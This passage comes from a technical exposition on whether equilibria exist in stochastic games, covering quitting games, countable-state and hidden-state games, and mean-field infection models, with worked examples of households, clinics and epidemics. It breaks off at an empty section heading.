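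That led researchers to study quitting games, in which each player can only continue or quit, everyone earns 0 while all continue, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. The three-person house is one. Solan and Vieille proved that a quitting game has an ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with any number of players, under two conditions:

- a player who quits alone gets 1;
- a player who quits together with others gets at most 1.

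The proof works backwards from the payoffs the players expect in the future. If they expect the payoffs $w$ after today, today's decision is a game played once, in which they receive $w$ if everyone continues. An equilibrium of that game gives the payoffs they expect at the start of today. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of payoff vectors, each an equilibrium payoff of the game defined by the next. In the three-person house, the sequence repeats (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1).

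The game must also end, because the players receive the promised payoffs only if someone eventually quits. Solan and Vieille therefore use approximate equilibria of the daily game in which someone quits with at least a small fixed probability. A player could gain slightly by deviating on any one day, and these gains might add up. Solan and Vieille prove that either the total gain stays small, or some player can quit alone and give everybody at least 1, in which case a stationary ε-equilibrium exists. The resulting strategies are cyclic, but the cycle's length may depend on ε, and nobody has found a bound on it.

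It is unknown whether quitting games always have an ε-equilibrium without the two conditions. A quitting game with no ε-equilibrium would answer the general question about stochastic games in the negative.

### Letting players share a signal

The existence problem is solved if the players can coordinate through an outside device. In a correlated equilibrium, a device sends each player a private signal, such as "stay in today", and no player can gain by disobeying. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff. The device sends signals every period and may use its own earlier signals, but it doesn't need to observe what the players do. The players punish one another only for disobeying a signal.

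A device that draws the random actions and later reveals what it recommended lets the other players tell at once whether Ben obeyed. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2023) proves that correlated ε-equilibria still exist with much more general payoffs, and that every game of this kind has at least one history after which an ordinary ε-equilibrium exists.

For quitting games, the device can be much simpler. The players only need to see the same random number each day, with no private signals. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) replaces even this device with chance events inside the game. It studies stopping games, which are like quitting games except that the payoffs from stopping may change at random over time. If future events provide enough randomness, such as an endless series of coin tosses that everyone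 sees, the players can use those events to coordinate, and an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players.

With three players, Simon and colleagues don't need this assumption, because the players can take turns in a cycle instead. With more than three, they don't know whether an ε-equilibrium exists without it. They also note that a three-player stopping game in continuous time may have no approximate equilibrium at all. So in an infection model, treating time as continuous rather than as a series of days can affect whether an equilibrium exists.

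### What remains open

In December 2025 Solan and Vieille solved another large class of games in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*. They allow any finite number of players and actions, and assume that:

- the game has exactly one state that isn't absorbing;
- everyone earns 0 in that state;
- everyone's payoff is positive in every absorbing state;
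- no connected component of the action profiles that keep the game going is rectangular.

We can check the last condition by listing all the action profiles that are certain to keep the game going, joining any two that differ in only one player's action, and splitting the list into connected components. A component is rectangular if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it.

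Suppose four people share a house, and the household breaks up if at least two of them vote for it on the same day or if Ana moves out. It continues if everyone stays without voting, or if one person votes and the others stay. These five profiles form one component, since cancelling the vote in any of the other four gives "everyone stays". The component isn't rectangular, because each person votes in one of the profiles but no profile has two votes. If the payoffs after the break-up are positive, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium payoff.

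In a quitting game, the only profile that keeps the game going is "everyone continues". A set containing a single profile is always rectangular, so the theorem doesn't cover quitting games.

The condition matters because it guarantees that some exits need two or more players to act together. Suppose two people each vote with probability 0.01 a day. They vote on the same day with probability 0.0001, so each votes about 100 times before the household breaks up. This gives the others enough data to check whether both are voting as often as they should, which they would not have if one player could end the game alone.

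The proof divides play into blocks. Solan and Vieille take the payoffs that players expect after a block as given, and construct strategies within the block that are nearly an equilibrium and have a positive chance of ending the game. They then link the blocks so that the payoffs match and the game is very likely to end before the last block. In these games, an equilibrium payoff for the long-run average is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, because the average payoff can only rise as the horizon grows.

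They leave open the cases where some absorbing payoffs aren't positive, players earn something before the game ends, or several states aren't absorbing. An infection model with many health states is usually an example of the last case.

The general question is whether a uniform equilibrium payoff exists in all finite stochastic games, however many players they have. Neyman, in his paper dated 22 July 2026, calls it "a foundational open problem in game theory". An online list of open problems in game theory includes this question and the one about quitting games. Neyman offers a meal in any restaurant in the world for an answer, but pays for the journey only if the answer is yes.

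His statement predates a large wave of AI-generated mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The collection includes faster algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. These names normally refer to two-player zero-sum games in which one player moves at a time, and the existence of an equilibrium in such games was never in doubt. In a paper dated 6 November 2026, Simon and colleagues still treat the existence of ε-equilibria in stopping games with more than three players as unknown. A modeller who needs the general result has reason to look for a newer answer, because mathematics is moving fast.

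### A class that suits many household models

Some games with absorbing states have equilibria for any number of players. Solan's examples are games with perfect information, in which only one player at a time has a choice, and games with additive rewards and additive transitions, in which payoffs and transition probabilities are sums of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that both classes have almost stationary equilibria, meaning that players follow a stationary profile and punish anyone who deviates from it.

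Ana and Ben's continuous-time game is additive. A healthy person's infection rate depends on their own protection and on who is ill, and only one person's health changes at a time. The rates of the events add up, and so do the transition probabilities if the modeller divides time into short periods. Each player's cost also depends only on the state and their own action. All of this holds for a household of ten, even if some members can become immune, become chronically ill or die. An equilibrium therefore exists in all these models, although the general existence question is open for three or more players.

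The model stops being additive if one person's precautions change how well another's work. For example, if an ill person's mask halves the infection rate and a healthy person's mask halves it again, the rate depends on the product of the two effects. Long periods also make the model non-additive, because the chance that two people fall ill on the same day is the product of their separate risks.

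## When there are infinitely many states or the infection is hidden

A count of cases has no natural upper limit, and the infected share of a population can be any number between 0 and 1. Even the model of Ana and Ben's small house needs infinitely many states if nobody can see who is ill, because the players then act on the probability that each person is ill. The existence proofs for finite games can fail in all these models.

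### Drifting away, and waiting forever

Suppose a clinic's waiting list grows by one patient a day with probability 0.3 and, unless it is empty, shrinks by one with probability 0.4. In the long run, the list is empty a quarter of the time and has three patients on average. If the probability of growth rises to 0.5, the list drifts upwards and eventually stays above any given length. The long-run share of time at each length is then zero, so the process has no stationary distribution. An average payoff calculated from these shares would be zero, even if the clinic lost 1 every day.

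The average length of the list can grow without bound even before the list starts to drift upward. It is 39 patients when the growth probability is 0.39, and 399 when it is 0.399. At 0.4 there is no drift, but the expected time between one empty list and the next is infinite, and so is the average length. If the clinic's precautions affect how many people fall ill, a small change in its behaviour can therefore change its costs by an arbitrarily large amount.

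An equilibrium can also fail to exist when payoffs are bounded. Suppose a health authority can release a vaccine on any day it chooses. If it releases the vaccine on day $n$, it earns 0 on each earlier day and $1 - 1/n$ on every day from then on. A later release always gives a higher long-run average, but never releasing the vaccine gives 0. The supremum is 1, and no strategy reaches it. The authority has only two actions each day, but the game needs infinitely many states to record how good the vaccine has become.

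As with the treatment that had no best intensity, discounting doesn't solve the problem. The best release date is day 32 at a discount rate of 0.1% a day and day 317 at 0.001%, and it gets later without limit as the rate approaches zero.

Even when a best response exists, simple strategies may also be inadequate. Suppose a player in state $n$ can stay and earn $1 - 1/n$ that day, or earn 0 and move up to state $n+1$. Staying $n$ days in each state before moving up gives a long-run average of 1. No deterministic stationary strategy achieves this, because it either stays forever in some state $n$ and averages $1 - 1/n$, or always moves up and averages 0. In a finite decision process, some deterministic stationary strategy is always optimal.

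### A pull towards small numbers

A Lyapunov condition rules out drift. It uses a function $W$ that assigns a non-negative number to each state and grows without limit as the state moves away from a bounded region. Outside a finite set $C$ of states, $W$ must fall on average by at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ per period, whatever the players do:

$$\sum_j p(j \mid i,a)\, W(j) \;\le\; W(i) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \notin C \text{ and all action profiles } a.$$

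In the clinic with growth probability 0.3, $W$ can be the length of the list, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C$ containing only the empty list. The list shrinks by an average of 0.1 patients a day, so a list of $n$ patients takes $10n$ days to clear on average.

This bound supports the optimality equation from the finite case. If the bias $h$ is set to zero for the empty list and daily costs lie between 0 and 1, the advantage of starting from any other length is at most the expected time until the list is empty, so $|h(n)| \le 10n$. The bias is finite in every state, although it grows with $n$. The argument that no deviation beats the gain also requires the expected bias after $t$ periods, divided by $t$, to tend to zero as $t$ grows. A modeller therefore has to limit how often the process visits distant states, especially if costs are higher there.

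Sennott (1994), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Unbounded Costs*, turns these requirements into an existence theorem. The game has countably many states, meaning that one can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions in each state, and the costs are non-negative but may be unbounded. The theorem assumes that, for every starting state $i$ and every stationary profile, including randomised ones:

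- the expected time to reach state 0 is at most a finite number $B(i)$, which does not depend on the profile;
- the expected sum of $B$ over the states visited before reaching 0 is finite;
- player $k$'s expected total cost before reaching 0 is at most a finite number $M_k(i)$, which does not depend on the profile;
- the expected sum of $M_k$ over the states visited before reaching 0 is finite.

For a process that starts in state 0, "reaching 0" means returning to it. Under these hypotheses the game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, possibly randomised, and each player's long-run average cost is the same from every starting state. This cost is the limsup of the expected averages, and no player can lower their own by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the history. If costs are bounded, the two conditions on $B$ are enough.

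The proof starts with discounted games. A stationary profile is an infinite list of probabilities, but the set of such lists is still compact if convergence is defined state by state. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to such sets, gives a discounted equilibrium. Sennott then compares each player's discounted cost from state $i$ with the cost from state 0. The difference lies between $-M_k(0)B(i)$ and $M_k(i)$ at every discount rate. There is therefore a sequence of discount rates tending to zero along which the strategies and these differences converge in every state. The limits satisfy the optimality equation, and the conditions on sums justify the cancelling argument.

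Sennott applies the theorem to data sources that share a server. The same calculation fits $K$ clinics that share one mobile treatment team. Each day the team treats one patient from a randomly chosen nonempty waiting list. Each clinic either admits its new patients or pays a fixed cost to turn them away, but all clinics must admit patients when every list is empty. An equilibrium exists if each clinic sometimes has no new patients and averages fewer than $1/K$ a day, and if very large clusters of cases are rare enough. For example, if the cost of a waiting list is proportional to its length, this last condition requires the number of new patients a day to have a finite third moment.

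The total number of waiting patients is the Lyapunov function. With two clinics and 0.4 new patients a day at each, this total falls on average by at least 0.2 a day until no one is waiting. Ten waiting patients therefore take at most 50 days to clear on average, whatever the clinics do.

In *Denumerable state stochastic games with limiting average payoff*, Borkar and Ghosh (1993) also obtain stationary equilibria from a Lyapunov condition. They allow infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact.

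Such a condition is demanding because it must hold whatever the players do. Suppose each case in an unlimited population leads to 1.2 new cases without precautions and 0.8 with them. The condition fails because the number of cases can grow forever if nobody takes precautions, even if every player has good reason to prevent that growth. A modeller can restore the condition by making the population finite, or by adding compulsory measures that take effect above some number of cases.

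Risk-averse players require a stronger stability condition. Ghosh, Golui and colleagues (2022), in *Nonzero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Continuous-Time Stochastic Games with Ergodic Costs*, use the criterion $\frac{1}{T}\ln E[e^{\text{total cost up to } T}]$, which gives extra weight to long, expensive outbreaks. If the chance that an outbreak lasts longer than $t$ falls like $e^{-\gamma t}$ and each unit of time costs $c$, the expected exponential cost is finite only if $\gamma > c$. So for bounded costs, Ghosh and colleagues require that, outside a finite set of states, $W$ falls at a proportional rate above the highest cost rate. *Nonzero-Sum Risk Sensitive Stochastic Games for Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2016) also assumes a proportional fall. Both papers assume irreducibility and prove that a stationary equilibrium exists.

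Ghosh and colleagues also point out that in continuous time, if players can react to everything that has happened, including one another's past actions, their strategies may not determine any probabilities over courses of play. They therefore let strategies depend only on the states so far and how long each lasted. Threats to punish players for past actions, which are very useful in discrete time, need extra care in such a model.

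### Forgetting the start at a uniform rate

A Doeblin condition limits the effect of the starting state. It requires a number of periods $m$, an $\alpha > 0$ and a probability distribution $\nu$ such that, from every state $s$,

$$P(s_{m+1} \in A \mid s_1 = s) \;\ge\; \alpha\, \nu(A) \quad \text{for every set of states } A.$$

In the one-person infection chain, someone is healthy tomorrow with probability at least 0.20 and ill with probability at least 0.02, whatever their health today. The condition therefore holds with $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22$. We can treat tomorrow's health as drawn, with probability 0.22, from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on today's health. The effect of the starting state therefore shrinks by 22% a day and adds up to at most $1/0.22$ days of illness.

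In any game where one $m$ and one $\alpha$ work for every stationary profile, the same calculation shows that the biases of any two states differ by at most $m/\alpha$ times the range of the payoffs. This bound also holds for discounted games at every discount rate, so the limit argument works even with infinitely many states.

The waiting list satisfies a Lyapunov condition but not a Doeblin condition, because no single $m$ is enough for lists of every length. For example, a list of 1,000 patients can't be empty within 999 days. Sennott calls a uniform bound on the bias very strong when there are infinitely many states. Such a bound is more natural for an infected share, which can't go above 1.

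The two conditions are closely related. Nowak's *N–Person Stochastic Games* defines uniform geometric ergodicity to mean that the distribution over states approaches its long-run limit at the same geometric rate from every starting state and under every stationary profile. One can characterise this property by a Lyapunov-type drift inequality with a bounded function $W$. If $W$ is unbounded, the property is weaker, and convergence may take longer from distant states. Nowak reports that Federgruen proved in 1978 that uniformly geometrically ergodic games with countably many states and bounded payoffs have stationary equilibria, and that Altman, Hordijk and Spieksma later weakened the assumption.

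When the state is continuous, the payoffs from a sequence of strategy profiles may converge only as local averages, a difficulty that doesn't arise with countably many states. Suppose there are two ways to play at each infected share, one better for Ana and the other better for Ben. Successive profiles could switch between them at every 1% of prevalence, then at every 0.1%, and so on. The limit then averages the two payoffs, and the average of two equilibrium payoffs may not be an equilibrium payoff. Levy later showed that a discounted game with a continuum of states may have no stationary Nash equilibrium.

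The players can solve this problem if they all see a new random number each period and use it to choose between the two ways to play, which makes the average attainable. Nowak proves that, with such a signal, a stationary correlated equilibrium exists for average payoffs under uniform geometric ergodicity. The theorem also requires compact action sets, bounded payoffs that are continuous in the actions, and transition probabilities that have densities with respect to one fixed distribution and vary continuously with the actions. Ghosh and Bagchi (1998), in *Stochastic games with average payoff criterion*, obtain a stationary Nash equilibrium without a shared signal, but only under additional separability conditions.

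An epidemic model with a continuous state need not satisfy a Doeblin condition. Li, Liu and Cui (2017), in *Threshold dynamics and ergodicity of an SIRS epidemic model with Markovian switching*, study a disease whose transmission rate changes at random with the environment. There are no players. Suppose the transmission rate is 0.3 in damp weather and 0.1 in dry weather, in a population scaled to size 1, and infected people recover or die at a total rate of 0.2. If the weather is damp 60% of the time, the basic reproduction number is

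$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.2} = 1.1 .$$

The disease persists and the model has a stationary distribution, although the disease would die out if the weather were always dry. If the weather is damp only 40% of the time, $\mathcal{R}_0$ is 0.9 and the disease dies out with probability 1. In the first climate, precautions that cut transmission by 10% would also make the disease die out, since they lower $\mathcal{R}_0$ to 0.99. The Doeblin condition fails if the model includes a population with no infection, because that population stays healthy while the disease may persist forever in others.

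### Games driven by continuous noise

A diffusion is a process that moves continuously under a steady push, called the drift, and random noise. Cohen and Fedyashov (2015), in *Nash Equilibria for non Zero-Sum Ergodic Stochastic Differential Games*, prove existence for diffusions in which two players control the drift:

$$dX_t = \big(AX_t + F(X_t) + \sigma R(u_t,v_t)\big)\,dt + \sigma\, dW_t .$$

Here $X_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers that describes the state, $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the players' actions, and $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise. Each player minimises the limsup of their expected average cost. The hypotheses are:

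- The matrix $A$ pulls the state back towards zero. For some $\mu, M > 0$, $\langle Ax,x\rangle < -\mu\|x\|^2$ for $x \neq 0$, and $\|e^{tA}\| \le Me^{-\mu t}$.
- The function $F$ is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded.
- The noise matrix $\sigma$ is constant and invertible, so noise affects every direction.
- The players' effect $R(u,v)$ is bounded.
- The running costs $L_i(x,u,v)$ are bounded and Lipschitz in $x$, with the same constant for all actions.
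- The generalised Isaacs condition holds. Let $H_i = z_i R(u,v) + L_i(x,u,v)$. For every $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ there must be actions $u^*$ and $v^*$, chosen measurably, such that $u^*$ minimises $H_1$ given $v^*$ and $v^*$ minimises $H_2$ given $u^*$.
- With these actions, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are continuous in $(z_1,z_2)$.

The vector $z_i$ measures how much player $i$'s future costs rise when noise pushes the state in each direction. The players therefore face a one-shot game with costs $H_1$ and $H_2$ at every instant. The Isaacs condition requires this game to have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

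The pull from $A$ works like a Lyapunov condition with $W(x) = \|x\|^2$, and the noise helps the effect of the starting state fade. Each player's optimality equation becomes a backward stochastic differential equation, in which a constant $\lambda^i$ replaces the gain and a function $y_i(x)$ replaces the bias. Cohen and Fedyashov start with $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, find the actions $u^*$ and $v^*$, solve both players' equations for those actions, and use the solutions to update $z_1$ and $z_2$. Bounds on $y_i$ and its slope ensure that a subsequence of the successive solutions converges. The limit gives an equilibrium in which actions depend only on the current state, and no player can do better by switching to a strategy that uses the history. The result extends to finitely or countably many players.

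The continuity condition can exclude simple models. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the case rate in two neighbouring towns, relative to its usual level, and let

$$dX_t = (-X_t - u_t - v_t)\,dt + dW_t ,$$

where each town chooses precautions between 0 and 1. If precautions cost $cu$, a town takes either full precautions or none, depending on whether its $z_i$ is above $c$. When $z_2$ crosses $c$, the second town switches abruptly and $H_1$ jumps, so the theorem doesn't apply. If precautions cost $cu^2/2$ instead, the best level is $z_i/c$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It changes continuously, and all the hypotheses hold if the cost of illness is bounded and Lipschitz.

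Models in which a disease can die out usually violate the noise condition, because the number of cases stops varying randomly when nobody is ill.

Cohen and Fedyashov also treat a game between a player who averages payoffs over time and one who discounts them, such as a health authority and a household. As the discount rate tends to zero, the solution of this game converges to that of the game in which both players average. *Stochastic differential games* (Borkar and Ghosh, 1992) uses occupation measures, which record the share of time spent in each combination of state and action. They are much like the variables in the linear program for a finite best response. The paper proves that equilibria exist in several classes of diffusion games with any finite number of players.

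*Ergodic McKean-Vlasov Games* (2025) rules out drift by definition, since it allows only stationary controls under which the state and actions converge in distribution. A candidate equilibrium therefore doesn't have to withstand deviations that would make the state drift.

### When nobody knows who is ill

Suppose Ana thinks that Ben is ill with probability 0.2, and he takes a test that detects 80% of infections and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability to

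$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.8 ,$$

and a negative result lowers it to 0.05. If Ben's health follows the one-person infection chain, the probability that he is ill the next day is 0.644 or 0.059. Further tests produce further probabilities, so a model with two states of health has a continuum of possible beliefs.

If everyone sees all actions and test results, the players share one belief about the hidden state. They can treat this belief as the state of a new stochastic game, in which each day's payoff is the expected payoff under the belief. Nothing in this game is hidden, but it has infinitely many states, so the existence theorems for finite games do not apply.

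Private test results make the problem harder still. If Ben tests at home and then puts on a mask, what Ana should conclude depends on his strategy, such as whether he wears one every day or only after a positive result. Ben's best action depends on what he thinks Ana will conclude, and hers depends on what she thinks he expects. A single shared probability can't summarise these beliefs about beliefs. The results below for two players with hidden states assume that signals are public.

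### One player with a hidden state

Hidden states can prevent even one player from having a best response. Suppose a patient has one of two permanent conditions, each with probability 1/2. Each day she can take a test that is right 60% of the time, or she can choose one of two irreversible treatments. The right treatment earns 1 a day forever, and the wrong one earns 0, as does testing. She can always reduce the risk of a mistake by testing more, but she has to stop eventually to earn anything. Her long-run average payoff can come as close to 1 as she likes without reaching it.

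She can still do well by stopping when one result leads the other by 10. She then chooses the right treatment with probability 98.3%, after about 48 days of testing on average. She only has to remember the current lead, which takes one of 19 values before she stops. Requiring a lead of 20 raises the probability of choosing correctly to 99.97%.

Saona Urmeneta (2025), in *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory*, presents a general version of this result for finite one-player problems with hidden states, known as partially observed decision problems. For every ε > 0, some strategy with finite memory comes within ε of the best long-run average, evaluated by the liminf. The standard definitions of the value also agree, including the limit over long horizons and the uniform value, which a player can nearly guarantee with a single strategy over all sufficiently long horizons.

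A player with finite memory keeps a limited number of entries and updates them after each signal. Keeping only the last few signals isn't always enough, because an old signal may still matter. No formula based on the numbers in the problem can give a limit on how much memory the player needs. Such a limit would let a computer find an approximate value by searching all strategies of that size, but Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can approximate the value in every problem of this kind.

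### How patience can fail to settle the outcome

With two players, the discounted value may not converge as the discount rate tends to zero. Ziliotto constructed a zero-sum game, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and public signals about a hidden state, in which this value oscillates between 1/2 and 5/9. The game therefore has no uniform value, whereas every finite zero-sum game with visible states has one.

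A simpler game with infinitely many actions gives the same two numbers. Ana earns 1 a day in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and Ben wants her to earn as little as possible. In the bad state, Ana chooses a number $a$. Play moves to the good state with probability $a$, but with probability $a^2$ she earns 0 forever. In the good state, Ben chooses a number $b$. Play moves to the bad state with probability $b$, but with probability $b^2$ Ana earns 1 forever.

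At a low discount rate $\lambda$, Ana's loss from risk and delay, $\ell_A$, is about $a + \lambda/a$, which is smallest at $a = \sqrt{\lambda}$. Ben's loss, $\ell_B$, is about $b + \lambda/b$. Ana's discounted payoff is close to $\ell_B/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$. Now suppose Ana can choose $a$ from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but Ben can choose $b$ only from 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

| $\sqrt{\lambda}$ | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Ana's payoff is close to |
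|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | 1/2 |
| 1/512 | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | $2.5\sqrt{\lambda}$ | 5/9 |
| 1/1,024 | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | 1/2 |
| 1/2,048 | $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ | $2.5\sqrt{\lambda}$ | 5/9 |

Ben's choice is sometimes exactly right and sometimes wrong by a factor of two, however patient the players become. When states are hidden, the same pattern can arise with finitely many actions, because each day of waiting can halve or quarter a probability in the shared belief.

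For games whose players aren't direct opponents, Renault and Ziliotto give a more troubling example in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. Their symmetric game has 13 states and four actions per player, and the players always know their current payoffs. For one choice of parameters, each player's equilibrium payoff is between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others. Both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1, so no selection of equilibrium payoffs converges as the players become more patient. The game also has no uniform equilibrium payoff.

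With these parameters, the problem remains even if each payoff changes by up to 0.00125. A device that sends the players private recommendations doesn't remove it either, although such devices guarantee a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff in every finite game with visible states. A modeller who knows only that the players are very patient can't predict whether they will earn about 0.3 or about 0.7.

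The set of equilibrium payoffs can fail to converge even when the state is visible. In another of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, an equilibrium can give each player a payoff of 1/2 only if the discount factor is $(1/2)^{1/N}$ for some whole number $N$. But the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs always converges in finite games with visible states.

### A Doeblin condition for beliefs

Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, show how to rule out such oscillations in zero-sum games. Let $B_m$ be the players' shared belief in period $m$. Their condition requires that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a period $m_\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta_\varepsilon > 0$ such that

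$$\forall (\sigma,\tau) \;\; \exists\, \bar b \;\; \forall b: \quad P^{b}_{\sigma,\tau}\big( \|B_{m_\varepsilon} - \bar b\|_1 \le \varepsilon \big) \ge \delta_\varepsilon .$$

In words, for every pair of strategies there is a belief $\bar b$ that the players have a positive chance of nearly reaching, whatever they believed at the start. The belief $\bar b$ can depend on the strategies, but $m_\varepsilon$ and $\delta_\varepsilon$ must be the same for every pair.

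Under this condition the game has a uniform value, which doesn't depend on the initial belief. If one can compute $m_\varepsilon$ and $\delta_\varepsilon$, an algorithm can approximate the value to any accuracy. But no algorithm can decide, for every game in this class, whether the value exceeds a given number.

The proof replaces the hidden game with a finite one by rounding beliefs to multiples of $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is a large whole number, and tracking recent history between roundings. It then compares the two games in long blocks. With high probability, the Doeblin condition brings the beliefs in the two games close together early in each block, and the players use the same strategies in both games for the rest of the block. The payoffs are therefore nearly equal, and the finite game has a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem.

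This algorithm is far from practical. For four hidden states and a rounding error of at most 0.1, the value of $\eta$ from the general bound in the proof is 160, which gives about 709,000 beliefs on the grid. The finite game also includes histories of up to 159 periods from each belief. With two actions per player and no signals, there are more than $10^{95}$ such histories from a single belief.

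The condition can be easy to check. If there are no signals, it holds if, for every pair of actions, there is a state that the process can reach from every state in one period. In the earlier daily model without outside infection, Ana and Ben are both healthy the next day with probability at least 0.04, whatever they do and whoever is ill today. The difference between any two initial beliefs therefore shrinks by at least 4% a day, and less than 2% of it remains after 100 days.

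With informative signals, it is enough that every combination of next state and signal has positive probability, whatever the current state and actions. This holds if people can be infected from outside, protection is imperfect, tests can give both false positives and false negatives, and everyone can fall ill or recover within a day. The condition is not necessary, since a perfect test rules out some combinations without creating a trap.

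Chatterjee and colleagues adapt Ziliotto's game to show that a game with signals can have no uniform value even if it satisfies a natural condition requiring the effect of the initial belief to fade along long histories. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff* (2014) instead uses a Lyapunov assumption and an artificial recurring state to bound the bias, and proves that a value and optimal strategies exist.

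These theorems concern players with opposed interests. For Ana and Ben, the Doeblin result shows what each can guarantee against a hostile opponent, but not that they have a Nash equilibrium. Their shared belief may repeatedly come close to the same point without ever returning to it exactly, so Sennott's theorem doesn't apply directly.

Occasional perfect tests solve this problem. Suppose a doctor visits the house on a random tenth of all days, tests everyone without error and announces the results. Under the same assumptions, each day there is a probability of at least 0.004 that the doctor visits and finds everyone healthy, whatever the players do, so the expected wait for such a visit is at most 250 days. After such a visit, everyone is certain that nobody is ill. The players can reach only countably many beliefs from any starting belief, because there are finitely many actions and test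 results. With bounded costs, Sennott's hypotheses hold with $B = 250$ in every state. The game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the shared belief. The doctor has to announce the results to everyone, because private results would leave the players without a shared belief.

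## Games with very many people

A model can have too many states even if everyone can see who is ill. If each person is either healthy or ill, ten people give 1,024 combinations, and a town of 10,000 gives a number with more than 3,000 digits. But in a town that size, one person hardly affects the overall infection level. A mean-field game assumes infinitely many people, so that no single person affects that level at all. Each person then has to solve a decision process with only a few states of their own.

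### Two conditions for an equilibrium

A stationary mean-field equilibrium consists of a strategy $\sigma$ and a distribution $\mu$, which gives the share of the population in each individual state. It satisfies two conditions:

1. If the distribution stays at $\mu$ forever, no other strategy gives a person a lower long-run average cost than $\sigma$.
2. If the distribution starts at $\mu$ and everyone uses $\sigma$, it stays at $\mu$.

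In continuous time, the first condition is the optimality equation with $\mu$ held fixed, and the second is a set of balance equations:

$$g = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a,\mu) + \sum_{s' \ne s} q(s' \mid s,a,\mu)\,\big(h(s') - h(s)\big) \Big],$$

$$\mu(s) \sum_{s' \ne s} q_\sigma(s' \mid s,\mu) = \sum_{s' \ne s} \mu(s')\, q_\sigma(s \mid s',\mu),$$

for every individual state $s$. Here $q_\sigma$ gives the transition rates under $\sigma$, which uses only actions that attain the minimum. Unlike Ana and Ben, a person here can ignore the effect of their own action on $\mu$, so the first equation has no term for it.

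### An infection that stays in the population

Suppose an unprotected healthy person falls ill at rate $2y$, where $y$ is the infected share of the population. Ill people recover at rate 1 and can catch the disease again. Illness costs 1 per unit of time. Perfect protection costs 0.15 per unit of time, and people who choose it keep it permanently. Ana could save money by protecting herself only while Ben was ill, but in a large population somebody is always ill, so stopping is never safe.

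If a share $u$ of the population goes unprotected, the infected share changes at the rate

$$\dot y = 2y(u-y) - y .$$

It settles at $u - 1/2$ if $u$ is above 1/2. Otherwise the disease disappears.

| Share who protect | Infected share of the population | Cost to an unprotected person | Cost to a protected person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.330 |
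| 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

People want to start protecting themselves in the first two rows and to stop in the last two. In equilibrium both choices must cost the same. An unprotected person is ill for a share $2y/(1+2y)$ of the time, so

$$\frac{2y}{1+2y} = 0.15, \qquad y = \frac{0.15}{2 \times 0.85} \approx 0.088 .$$

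Only unprotected people become infected, and 15% of them are ill, so unprotected people make up $0.088/0.15 \approx 58.8\%$ of the population. The other 41.2% use protection.

The average cost at equilibrium is twice what it needs to be. If half of the population used protection, the disease would disappear and the average cost would be 0.075. But each protected person could then reduce their own cost by 0.15 by stopping.

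The calculation doesn't determine who uses protection, and nobody has to use it permanently. If all healthy people switch it on and off at random, so that 45.2% of them have it on at any moment, the shares are the same, with 8.8% of the population ill and 41.2% using protection.

If the transmission rate is $\beta$ instead of 2 and protection costs $c$, the infected share is $c/((1-c)\beta)$, provided that $c$ is below $1 - 1/\beta$. If the cost is higher, nobody uses protection. As long as some people use protection, a more contagious disease infects fewer people in equilibrium. For example, at a transmission rate of 4, 70.6% use protection, so only 4.4% are ill. Everyone's cost is still 0.15. With 1,000 computers and an infection rate of 2/1,000 per contact, Trajanovski and colleagues' formula for computer networks gives 589 unprotected computers, almost the same split as in the original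 example.

In a second stationary equilibrium, nobody is ill and nobody uses protection. It satisfies both conditions, but a single case would start an epidemic. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2018), in *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, therefore look for equilibria in which the distribution is also stable, meaning that it returns to $\mu$ after a small disturbance if behaviour stays the same. Of these two equilibria, only the one with 8.8% infected is stable.

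### When an equilibrium exists

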